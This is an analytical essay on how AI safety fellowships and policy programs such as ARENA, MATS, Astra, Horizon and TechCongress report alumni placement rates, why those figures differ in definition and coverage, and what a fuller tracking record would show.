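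A good outcome for such a person is a change from where they started, such as a part-time role alongside their old job or a place on a more selective program like MATS or LASR, which TARA aims to prepare people for. It could also be a better-informed decision to stay where they are. TARA recorded some of this by asking participants how motivated they were to pursue a career in AI safety compared with before the course. Fifteen of the 19 were more motivated, six of them much more, and one was less motivated, mainly because the curriculum was hard. Motivation is an intention, so this measure has the same weaknesses as the answers ARENA collects on its last day. A better measure would be the number of hours a week each person spends on safety work, recorded before the course and again a year later.

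The organizers thought they should have done more for participants after the course and pointed them toward firmer next steps. In their later follow-up, nine of 15 graduates had taken such a step. If those 15 were among the 19 who finished the first course, then between 47 and 68 percent of the 19 had done so, depending on the four missing from the follow-up. The number who had taken such a step would also have at least doubled in the months after the course ended, and a program that stopped tracking in June would have missed more than half of them.

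### Programs run by employers

The Anthropic Fellows Program pays researchers and engineers to work on safety projects that Anthropic's staff propose and supervise. Anthropic launched it as a six-month pilot and planned for 10 to 15 fellows. The program now lasts four months, and more than 200 people have taken part since early 2025. Anthropic has published several different figures for the share of fellows it hires.

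| Where | Share | What it counts | Out of |
|---|---|---|---|
| Call for the 2026 cohorts, in a copy on a job site | over 40% | joined Anthropic full-time | first cohort |
| Job posting that closed in January 2026 | over 40% | received a full-time offer | "previous cohorts" |
| Current announcement, for the January 2027 cohort | over 35% | joined Anthropic to work full-time on AI safety | "past cohorts" |

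The versions differ in ways that could each change the percentage. Some fellows may turn down an offer, so Anthropic's January 2026 posting and the copy of Anthropic's call can both be exactly right only if nearly everyone accepted. Anthropic's current announcement adds the words "on AI safety", which exclude a fellow who joined a product team. The number of participants has also grown. If the first cohort had the planned 10 to 15 people, over 40 percent meant five to seven hires. If all of the 200 or so participants had finished by now, over 35 percent would mean at least 70, and fewer if some are still in the program. Built In's *This Anthropic Fellowship Offers $3,850 a Week*, a trade press article, puts the share who received an offer at 25 to 50 percent in previous cohorts, which may be the range from one cohort to another.

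Despite the changes of wording, this is the easiest kind of placement to count. The employer has a record of everyone it hired, with the start date and team, so nobody has to fill in a survey or be traced through LinkedIn, and no missing answers widen the bounds. Anthropic also knows which of its hires do safety work, though outsiders have to trust its classification.

The share mainly reflects Anthropic's recruiting. It depends on how many safety positions the company has open and on whether it admits fellows it already hopes to hire. In the January posting, Anthropic asked for people who "would be interested in a full-time role at Anthropic" and noted that strong performance during the program might show that a fellow would fit in there. The four-month program is therefore partly a long job interview. If Anthropic stopped hiring next year, the share would drop to zero even if the fellows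 were just as good and other employers wanted them just as much.

A fellow who turns down Anthropic for the UK AI Security Institute also lowers the share Anthropic hires, although the field gains just as much. Anthropic says it has supported "many more" fellows to work full-time on safety at other organizations, but gives no number. The share of past fellows who work on safety anywhere could therefore be as low as 35 percent or close to 100 percent. To find out, Anthropic would have to ask or trace the fellows it did not hire, as every other program does.

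Sorting alumni into safety and non-safety jobs may become harder. USC Viterbi's *Apply Today Anthropic Fellows Program*, a university careers notice for the January 2027 start, lists tracks in machine learning systems and performance and in reinforcement learning alongside those in AI safety and AI security. A fellow from the performance track who joins Anthropic to make training run faster is probably not a safety hire. If Anthropic includes such fellows when it calculates the share of alumni in safety work, that share will fall as these tracks grow. If it excludes them, the figure will describe only part of the program.

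### A program close to many employers

The Astra Fellowship is a five-month program at Constellation, a research center in Berkeley that hosts people from many safety organizations. Its technical mentors come from Redwood Research, Truthful AI, OpenAI and Anthropic, among others. Constellation's *Astra Fellowship* reports that over 80 percent of the first cohort are "now working full-time in AI safety roles". Their employers include Redwood, METR, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the British and American government institutes that test AI models.

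Constellation doesn't give the size of that first cohort or the date of the count, and it has used "now" over a long period. The same sentence appears on the page for the cohort that started in January 2026 and, almost word for word, in *Astra Fellowship Empirical Stream*, the call for the cohort that runs from September 2026 to February 2027. A spring 2026 forum post, *Astra Fellowship*, instead gives 80 percent as the share of the first cohort who "landed" full-time safety roles after the program. Anyone who landed such a role and later left the field would still count toward that figure, but not toward the share working in safety "now". Neither figure includes people who started in January 2026.

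Constellation expects many Astra fellows to join the organizations that take part in the program, and the program's best-known alumni did. Michael Chen worked with METR during the program and joined its policy team straight afterwards. Aryan Bhatt had a mentor from Redwood, now leads a team there and has become an Astra mentor. Eli Lifland and Romeo Dean say they founded the AI Futures Project with Daniel Kokotajlo, whom they first worked with through Astra.

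So part of Astra's 80 percent is hiring by the host, as at Anthropic, but Astra has several hosts, which makes its figure somewhat better evidence of demand in the field. Constellation could make it much better evidence by publishing how many fellows were hired by their own mentor's organization, by another participating organization, and by an organization with no part in the program. Two programs may also count the same hire, because Constellation handles applications for Anthropic's fellowship and some Astra mentors take part through their own employers' programs.

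### Policy programs and the two meanings of placement

In a policy fellowship, "placement" usually means the office where the fellow works during the program. The fellowship pays an expert's salary and finds a congressional committee, federal agency or think tank to take them on. Programs and readers also use "placement" for where the fellow works after the fellowship.

The Horizon Fellowship places experts in AI, biotechnology and other new technologies in Washington. Fellows train remotely and part-time from January to March. In April and May they apply to host organizations, with introductions and interview practice from Horizon, and most start work in the summer. Horizon pays the salary ($130,000 for a mid-level fellow), and the host directs the work. Binghamton University's *Apply for the Horizons Fellowship and Launch your Tech Career* (2026), which reproduces Horizon's call for 2027,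 gives a rate of "nearly 100%" for matching fellows with hosts.

In a job advertisement from early 2026, *Senior Program Associate, Accelerator Fellowship*, Horizon claims that its fellows "have a 100% placement rate". This rate shows that offices in Washington want a technical expert whose salary Horizon pays, but not that they would hire one themselves. A reader used to the figures from MATS could easily take it to mean that every alumnus found a job.

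In its 2027 call, Horizon also reports that over 90 percent of alumni moved to "full-time roles in policy and government" after the fellowship. It doesn't say how many alumni there were, but in its call a year earlier it wrote "more than 90% of our dozens of alumni". Horizon had placed more than 80 fellows from 2022 to early 2026, but a fellowship can last up to two years, so some of those fellows were still in their host offices and not yet alumni.

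TechCongress, which places technologists with members and committees of Congress, also uses "placed" to mean assigned to a host office. Its *Where They're Serving* announces where the 15 fellows of the 2026 cohort "have placed". TechCongress has published a head count for later jobs. According to its *From Fellows to Staffers* (2025), the program had put 130 fellows on Capitol Hill by December 2025, of whom 30 had become full-time congressional staffers and five more were about to.

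Thirty-five out of 130 is 27 percent. TechCongress named the five newest staffers with their offices, titles and subjects, so anyone can check them. A staff job can be far from AI safety work, since only two of the five portfolios name AI and the others range from defense technology to telecommunications and trade. It is unclear whether the 35 are all alumni who ever became staffers or only those who still are, because TechCongress describes them both ways.

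TechCongress wrote in a 2025 post about two conferences that two thirds of its alumni work in "the public sector and social impact spaces", and in a job board description that over two thirds of fellows "stay in the public sector". Only the first description covers alumni who work at charities. Two thirds of 130 is about 87 people, some 52 of whom would work outside Congress, in agencies, state governments or nonprofits.

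The programs would treat the same career differently. Take an invented fellow who leaves a Senate committee office.

- If she joins the State Department, Horizon and TechCongress both count her as a success, but she is not one of TechCongress's 35 staffers.
- If she joins a think tank, Horizon counts her, since its category is "policy and government" and some of its fellows spend the fellowship itself at think tanks. TechCongress counts her only under the wording that includes "social impact".
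- If she joins the policy team of an AI company, TechCongress presumably leaves her out. Horizon's category could include her, since the job is full-time and in policy, but all three later employers that it names are government bodies.

GovAI, an AI governance research institute, runs its own fellowships. Its page for the *Summer Fellowship 2026, Applied Track* lists leading AI companies alongside governments, think tanks and universities as places where alumni hold influential roles, but gives no figures for any of them. For a program concerned with AI risk, the number of alumni who go to companies is at least as interesting as the number who stay in government.

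Readers can also easily mistake a 90 percent retention rate for the program's effect. The People Lab, a research group at Harvard, has measured the effect of four American public service fellowships. *How do public service fellowship programs impact fellows' career trajectories?* uses data on more than 2,000 applicants to compare fellows with finalists who had similar motivation. In the year after the fellowship, fellows were 30 percentage points more likely than finalists to hold a government job, and they remained significantly more likely to work in government up to eight years after starting the fellowship. If 90 percent of a program's fellows and 60 percent of its finalists work in government, the program's effect is 30 percentage points.

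### Lists of alumni without a share

Four of the programs publish the names of alumni, their employers or both, without a placement share.

Pivotal, a London fellowship in AI safety and governance, reports how many alumni it has but not what share went to particular destinations, while LASR does the reverse. Pivotal says it has had 129 alumni over seven cohorts. In the same call, it listed some of their destinations, including the UK AI Security Institute, GovAI, Google DeepMind, and PhD programs at Oxford and Stanford. The list also includes Anthropic's fellowship, so Pivotal counts further training as a destination. It published high satisfaction scores as well, but warned that such scores "could be easily gamed".

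Pivotal publishes an acceptance rate for fellowship extensions that could be mistaken for a placement rate. In late 2025, Pivotal's *AI Safety Research Fellow / Senior Research Fellow* reported that 70 percent of fellows in the latest cohort who applied for an extension received funding for it. By spring 2026 the acceptance rate was about 90 percent. Both figures measure how many applicants got more time in the program, and neither measures how many fellows found jobs.

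ERA, a fellowship in Cambridge, has supported more than 200 fellows. Its *Alumni outcomes* list names 27 of them and their employers. ERA chose these examples because they work on reducing the risks of advanced AI, so they can't be used to calculate a placement rate. The list is also out of date. ERA lists Claire Dennis at the Centre for the Governance of AI, but a profile higher on the same page has her at Microsoft. ERA also lists Edward Kembery at the Centre, while Constellation lists him as an Astra mentor from the Safe AI Forum. When ERA published a similar set of examples in 2023, it wrote that they were not meant as proof of impact and that it was working on a separate evaluation, which it might publish.

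GovAI's 2025 annual report lists Google DeepMind, the US Senate and the UK AI Security Institute as places where alumni of its programs went that year. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, also runs a fellowship. Its *2026 AI Policy Fellows* gives the current fellows' names and biographies, which show where they came from. One had just finished a fellowship at GovAI.

*Where do AI Safety Fellows go?*, an analysis by an outside researcher, covers more than 600 profiles from nine fellowships, including ERA, Pivotal, GovAI and IAPS. It found that around 80 percent of alumni were still working in AI safety. This matches the figure MATS was using at the time, but doesn't independently confirm it, because MATS is one of the nine fellowships.

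*Where do AI Safety Fellows go?* also has a large gap in its data, which the researcher acknowledged. It includes only people who mentioned the fellowship on LinkedIn, an estimated third to half of all alumni, according to its data notes. If that estimate is right, the share of all alumni working in AI safety could be anywhere from 27 to 93 percent at one-third coverage, or from 40 to 90 percent at one-half. The true share is probably below 80 percent, because people who work in AI safety have more reason to list the fellowship than people who have, for example, gone back to banking. The researcher described the results as "directional", which seems right, and they can't be used to rank the nine programs.

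### Whether any two of the figures can be compared

No two programs' figures can be compared directly, because every program sorts jobs differently. Most pairs also differ in at least one other choice that prevents comparison.

LASR's 90 percent and Astra's 80 percent are hard to compare, though both describe technical researchers who moved into AI safety. LASR's figure covers the alumni of all its previous cohorts, while Astra's covers only its first. LASR also probably counts PhD students, whereas Astra counts full-time roles in organizations. If some of the remaining fifth of Astra's first cohort are writing doctoral theses on AI safety, Astra's share could be higher than LASR's under LASR's definition.

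Horizon and TechCongress are more alike as programs, because both pay experts to work in government offices in Washington. However, a think tank job counts fully toward Horizon's figure and only sometimes toward TechCongress's. TechCongress alumni have also had longer to move on, since the program is on its sixteenth cohort and Horizon placed its first fellows in 2022. If a tenth of the alumni still in public service left it each year in both programs, a program whose alumni finished one year ago would report 90 percent, and one whose alumni finished four years ago would report 66 percent. Those are close to the two published figures, even though the programs in this example are equally good at keeping people in public service.

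TARA and ARENA come closest to being comparable. They teach much of the same material, and both have reported on everyone who finished, soon after the end of the course. They also learn the outcomes in nearly the same way and divide by nearly the same group. Their results can't be compared only because they sort jobs differently. ARENA counts confirmed full-time safety roles, while the four people TARA counts had part-time roles or a place on a research program. If each program published separate numbers for full-time jobs, part-time roles and further fellowships, a reader could compare the two courses, after allowing for the offers that ARENA's participants already had when they arrived.

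No other fellowship publishes an equivalent of Anthropic's 35 percent, although MATS and Astra could both calculate one by counting the fellows hired by their mentors' organizations. Anthropic's figure covers a single employer, which makes it look low beside MATS's 75 percent.

TARA and TechCongress are also the only programs of the six that give the number of people behind their figures, so readers can recalculate only those two programs' figures on another basis. The table leaves out Pivotal, ERA, GovAI and IAPS, which publish no placement share.

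| Program | Published outcome | Out of | Recorded | Method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LASR Labs | 90% have gone on to work in AI safety or security | alumni of previous cohorts, number not given | not stated | not stated |
| TARA, soon after the course | 4 people: 1 research program, 3 part-time safety roles | 19 who finished (21 started) | mid-2025 | organizers' report; all 19 answered the final survey |
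| TARA, follow-up | 9 people with a fellowship or safety role | 15 graduates tracked | within a year | tracking by the program |
| Anthropic Fellows Program | over 35% joined Anthropic to work on safety | fellows from past cohorts, number not given | not stated | not stated, presumably hiring records |
| Astra (Constellation) | over 80% now in full-time safety roles | first cohort only, number not given | "now", undated | not stated |
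| Horizon Fellowship | over 90% moved to full-time policy or government roles | all alumni, "dozens" in 2025 | after the fellowship, date not given | not stated |
| TechCongress, Congress only | 35 became congressional staffers (27%) | 130 fellows placed | December 2025 | head count, latest five named |
| TechCongress, wider | two thirds in the public sector or social impact work | alumni, number not given | 2025 | not stated |

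## What the numbers leave out

Adding up the programs' figures would not give the number of people who have entered AI safety, even if every program sorted jobs in the same way. Many people attend more than one program, and each program can count the same job.

### One job, several programs

ARENA treats a place on another fellowship as a success. In the call for its seventh edition, it listed alumni who had become MATS scholars or LASR and Pivotal participants before those who had become safety engineers at Apollo Research, METR and the UK AI Security Institute. Some people join ARENA after another fellowship, and others complete several. One fellow listed in ERA's *Our Fellows* had already completed ARENA and at least two other programs.

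A hypothetical software engineer might finish ARENA in February, join MATS in June, stay for the extension and start work at a safety nonprofit the following March.

| When | What happens | ARENA can report | MATS can report |
|---|---|---|---|
| February | Finishes ARENA, plans to apply for safety jobs | One participant pursuing safety roles | Nothing |
| June | Starts at MATS | One alumnus on a further fellowship | One fellow |
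| March | Starts at the nonprofit | One alumnus in a safety job | One alumnus in a safety job |

Every entry is accurate, but a funder who supports both programs, as Coefficient Giving has, would read about the same engineer as if they were three alumni, two in safety jobs and one on a further fellowship.

Counting people twice because they attended two programs distorts totals more than percentages. Suppose 15 of ARENA's 30 alumni and 75 of MATS's 100 alumni hold safety jobs, for a total of 90. If six people attended both programs and five of them hold safety jobs, the correct total is 85. The combined share rounds to 69 percent either way (90 of 130, or 85 of 124). The error appears when someone uses the percentages to calculate a head count for the whole field.

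*Where do AI Safety Fellows go?*, an outside analysis of LinkedIn profiles, found that 139 of 647 alumni (21.5 percent) had done at least one other fellowship. Eighty had done one before and 72 had done one after, so 13 had done both. Of 84 ERA alumni, 17 went on to another fellowship, about twice as many as had come from one, while 33 of 218 MATS alumni had done a fellowship before and 15 did one after.

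The analysis also counts a few people twice. Its alumni numbers for the nine fellowships add up to 665, 18 more than the total of 647, so about 18 people probably appear under two fellowships. The true overlap is likely larger, because the researcher also found at least 43 direct moves between pairs of the nine, including 13 between GovAI and ERA. The researcher's count of seven direct moves between MATS and ARENA is probably too low, because the researcher thought people were much less likely to list junior programs on LinkedIn.

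A commenter on the analysis said that, on average, 10 percent of each MATS cohort had done MATS before, so adding up cohorts overstates the number of people even within one program. The unsigned analysis of MATS admissions avoids double counting by assigning each survey respondent to their latest cohort, but this removes returning participants from their earlier cohorts' results.

These overlaps are large compared with the field. Kidd has put the field's size at 2,000 to 4,000 full-time workers, and one review of the talent shortage estimated that research programs would graduate 2,000 to 2,500 fellows in 2026 alone. If each fellow were a new safety worker, the field would grow by 50 to 125 percent in a year. That is implausible, partly because some fellows will go through several programs and some already work in safety.

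### Where people started

ARENA 8.0's six confirmed jobs all predated the course, which shows why a program needs to record what people were doing when they arrived. Both main programs already collect similar information.

For ARENA 4.0, staff used participants' CVs to sort them by current job. According to a footnote in its report, ARENA counted people as alignment researchers only if they were working on alignment full-time, as employees, interns, mentees or independent researchers. Someone who had left a safety fellowship the month before, or who did safety research at weekends, fell into another category. ARENA warned that the sorting might contain mistakes. The categories differ from those in its last-day survey, so readers can't tell how many of the four people with confirmed jobs were already alignment researchers.

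*Do AI-safety engagement signals predict ranking?* describes the Summer 2026 application form, on which MATS asked applicants to list the safety courses, programs and organizations they had been involved with and say how long they had been engaged with the field. *Do returning applicants do better than first-timers?*, part of the same analysis, reports that about a quarter of applicants (569 of roughly 2,200) had applied before, so they were already trying to get into safety work. MATS could use answers like these to publish its placement share separately for newcomers and for people already in the field, but it gives a single figure for all alumni.

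It is harder to know who would have been hired anyway. Two readers raised this under the ARENA 4.0 report. The first asked how much the course had cost, to compare it with other training or with what participants might have done instead. ARENA didn't give the cost, but replied that the course was among the most cost-effective in technical safety. Its reasons included strict selection, a low cost for each extra participant, and the four participants' "immediate transitions" into safety roles.

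The second reader, who wondered how four people had been hired so quickly, also asked what would have happened without the course. That question was more important, but no one answered it under the report. In a later discussion, a commenter who seemed to speak for ARENA said the team had looked at people near the admission threshold and found that attending did have an effect, though it might come from the signal that a place at ARENA sends to employers. ARENA has not published this comparison.

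Kidd has answered the same question for MATS by describing what junior researchers would do without such programs. He wrote that they would apply for funding, move to a city with a research community and hope that a mentor replied to their emails. He said that MATS rejects many very proficient researchers and engineers, including some with safety experience, who can't find anything better, and that fellows who had done safety research before generally thought the program was much better than their other options. In a later discussion he argued that the strongest applicants would presumably take a better offer if they had one.

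This is a reasonable argument that MATS was the best option open to its fellows at the time. It doesn't show where they would have been two years later without the program, and Kidd doesn't claim that it does. He describes the purpose of MATS as speeding up people who are already likely to enter the field, more than converting people who are not. If he is right, the share of fellows placed in safety jobs would be a poor measure of the program even with perfect data. A fellow who gets a safety job in 2026 because of MATS, but would otherwise have got one in 2028, is included in a 2028 count either way. The time before a fellow's first safety job would be a better measure.

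A placement rate shows what people did after a program, but it doesn't measure the program's effect because it leaves out what the same people would have done without the program.

### What a job title does not show

A three-month contract and a permanent post each count as one placement on the day the program checks. Repeating the check helps only if the program follows individuals. For example, a cohort could have 40 alumni in safety jobs after one year and 40 after two, but if only 25 people appear in both counts, 15 have left safety jobs and 15 others have found them.

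A job title also doesn't measure how much the work matters. People in the field disagree about whether whole lines of research help. Kidd has mentioned reinforcement learning from human feedback, the standard method of training models on people's judgments of their answers, which some researchers consider good for safety and others harmful. Even where people agree on whether a line of research helps, individual impact may vary enormously, and a placement share counts everyone equally. Someone who has selected participants for ML4Good, which runs short AI safety training camps, guessed that the top three people in a group of 15 often have more impact than the other 12 combined.

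Placement counts also leave out the candidates whom alumni displace. If an alumnus takes a post that an equally good candidate would otherwise have filled, the program's count rises by one but the field gains nobody. The displaced candidate might even be an alumnus of another fellowship. How often such displacement happens depends on how many good candidates employers have, and the evidence on that is mixed.

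In a recent set of interviews with safety organizations and people trying to join them, one organization had received 670 applications for a single special-projects job. Another hiring manager routinely saw at least 20 candidates per round who looked qualified to advance immediately. This suggests that people who get these jobs often displace other qualified candidates. But some positions stayed open for months, and one employer found that candidates with impressive résumés did surprisingly badly in trial work, so an applicant who looks like an equal replacement on paper may not be one.

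Some jobs seem to be much harder to fill than others. *What 38 AI Safety Hiring Managers Told Us They're Looking For*, a newsletter by Conor at the careers organization 80,000 Hours, lists chiefs of staff, people with policy experience, Mandarin speakers and European citizens who know about AI. An alumnus who meets one of these needs is less likely to have displaced another candidate. A single placement percentage doesn't capture this, because a program that trains junior researchers for crowded openings could report the same percentage as one that supplies people employers struggle to find.

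A placement can be valuable even when the employer had another good candidate. Fellowships screen candidates, which saves employers time even if they would eventually have found someone as good. Alumni can also create jobs. When critics said in 2023 that the field had too few positions for the people it was training, MATS replied that some of its alumni's projects were attracting funding and hiring others.

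Only employers can say who else they would have hired. When an alumnus starts work, a program could ask the hiring manager what the organization would have done if that person had not applied. 80,000 Hours has partly done this for its headhunting, and reported 15 cases in which an organization hired someone it wasn't otherwise considering.

### People who drop out of view

Every program has alumni who leave early, stop looking for safety work or go back to their old careers. Programs lose track of these alumni most easily, but would learn the most from them.

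If 75 percent of a program's alumni work in safety, the other 25 percent may include a software engineer who decided after careful thought that safety research wasn't for her, another who applied for 40 jobs and gave up, and a third who is still applying. The program did its job for the first. The second might have needed introductions or money, and the third might still need them. The first two look the same in a list of employers because both are back at software companies.

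Tracking alumni through public profiles also misses some of them. One commenter on *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?* noticed that it covers only 218 MATS alumni, although MATS claimed 446 at the time. The commenter suspected that many of the missing people had left the field, and thought it less likely that they were senior people who may have removed MATS from their profiles to get fewer unsolicited messages.

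The interviews mentioned above suggest why people give up. They were with 18 experienced professionals trying to move into AI safety from fields such as policy, law, technology and operations. Thirteen of them, who averaged 15 years of experience, called the move the most complicated career change they had ever made. Most had spent hundreds of hours on applications, courses, fellowships and conferences. At least three had left stable, well-paid jobs while they had families to support. One went through eight hiring stages over eight months for a job managing a small team. Three had received a transition grant or a paid fellowship.

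Seven of the professionals came to feel they couldn't keep going. Alumni of transition programs also told the interviewers that a meaningful number of people in their cohorts, some with long experience in technology or finance, had concluded that the field wasn't open to them and gone elsewhere. Five interviewees had started their own projects after months of trying the usual routes. Their profiles would list them as founders, and a program might count them among its better outcomes.

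The interviewees are not a sample of fellowship alumni, so the numbers can't be used to estimate how many alumni give up. Most of them came forward after the interviewers published an earlier article on the subject, and people who have found the process painful have more reason to volunteer. The interviewers also didn't separate people who had found safety work from those still looking. But the interviews show that moving into the field can take longer than the four months ARENA allows for a confirmed job to start, and that some people stop partway.

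### A record that would close the gaps

A program could fix most of these omissions by keeping a short record for each person.

| What to record | What it makes visible |
|---|---|
| Everyone who started, including those who left early | Early leavers |
| Work, study and any job offers on the first day | People already in safety, and offers that predate the program |
| Status 6, 12 and 24 months after the program | Late successes, short jobs and people who leave the field |
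| Employer and content of the work, in separate columns | Capabilities jobs at labs, safety work without an employer |
| Other fellowships attended, before and after | Double counting |
| "Unknown", as a category of its own | Missing answers |

The result might look like this for an invented cohort of 30 starters, with the employer and work content columns combined to save space.

| Status | First day | 6 months | 12 months | 24 months |
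|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety job at an organization | 5 | 8 | 13 | 14 |
| Independent safety research | 2 | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| Safety PhD | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Further fellowship | 0 | 7 | 3 | 0 |
| Other work or study | 22 | 6 | 6 | 7 |
| Looking for work | 0 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Unknown | 0 | 1 | 2 | 4 |

After two years, 18 of the 30 do safety work in some form, compared with eight on the first day. The share is between 60 and 73 percent, depending on how many of the four people nobody could find also work in safety. If the program left out those four and the first-day count, it could report that 69 percent of its alumni (18 of 26) work in safety. That would be accurate for the alumni it found, but a reader would not know that eight people were already doing safety work before they came.

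The table still can't show how many of the ten additional people would have found safety jobs without the program. It also leaves out turnover, so the program should add the number of people who held safety jobs at both 12 and 24 months.

An evaluation specialist who audited 17 AI safety talent programs in 2026 found that only two published a response rate for the survey behind their outcome figures, and none had published a follow-up of rejected applicants. Talos, a governance fellowship, has given the head count behind its 70 percent figure (58 of 83 alumni). In response to the audit, ML4Good published an impact assessment that it had previously used only to apply for funding. The assessment includes a response rate and an attempt to estimate outcomes for the people who hadn't replied.

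### What the fuller record would cost

The programs are small and busy, and some of their supporters think measurement is a poor use of money at this stage. One commenter suggested skipping the impact analyst, choosing a single short-term measure and hiring a good product manager to improve it. Kidd thinks the most important results of MATS, such as new organizations and leading roles, usually take 6 to 18 months to appear, a long wait for a program that believes it has only a few years to help.

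Both objections are stronger against an elaborate study than against a simple record. If finding and reading a profile takes ten minutes, checking an ARENA edition of 30 people at three dates takes 15 hours. Checking a MATS cohort of 120 takes 60 hours, spread over two years, and neither task requires delaying a cohort. The harder part is probably making sure someone still does the 24-month check after the staff changes, which is easier if the program sets the dates before the cohort begins.

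Alumni also get tired of surveys. While ARENA 4.0 was still running, only 12 of its 33 participants filled in the feedback form for the week on testing models. People who left two years ago have less reason to answer. A program can limit its questions to things it can't look up, such as whether a lab job is in safety, how long the funding lasts, and whether the person is still looking. It could also pay for answers. One commenter on the audit proposed giving rejected applicants $50 each to say what they were doing now. At that price, MATS could have paid the roughly 85 alumni who didn't answer its 2024 survey for about $4,250 in total, less than it will pay one fellow for a month in Winter 2027.

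Privacy is the more serious difficulty. Applicants give a program their details so that it can decide whether to admit them, and research on their careers is a different purpose. The specialist who audited the 17 programs recommended asking for permission with a checkbox on the application form. For past applicants, a program would need to get new consent or document a legitimate reason for using their data. Removing double counting takes more than this, because programs also have to identify the alumni they share. Kairos, a field-building organization, is developing a shared database of program participants and job applicants who have agreed to be included. Without a shared database, programs can at least ask alumni which other fellowships they attended and publish how many attended others.

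Small cohorts are hard to describe without identifying someone. When ARENA wrote that one of its 26 participants was heading for work between AI safety and biosecurity, the other 25 presumably knew who it was. Other fields set a minimum size for published groups. The National Resident Matching Program matches doctors with training posts in American hospitals. To protect confidentiality, it required at least 25 respondents for each data point on the demographics of fellowship applicants in its *Charting Outcomes Demographics SMS Narrative 2025* (2025).

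A safety fellowship with the same rule could publish percentages for the invented cohort of 30, but not separate ones for the eight people who started in safety work. To do that, it would have to pool four such cohorts, which would take more than a year at ARENA's recent pace and would hide differences between cohorts. A lower minimum seems reasonable for jobs, which many people announce on LinkedIn anyway, but people rarely announce that they are unemployed or have given up. Under a minimum of 25, MATS could not have published its finding that three of 18 extension fellows had no employment.
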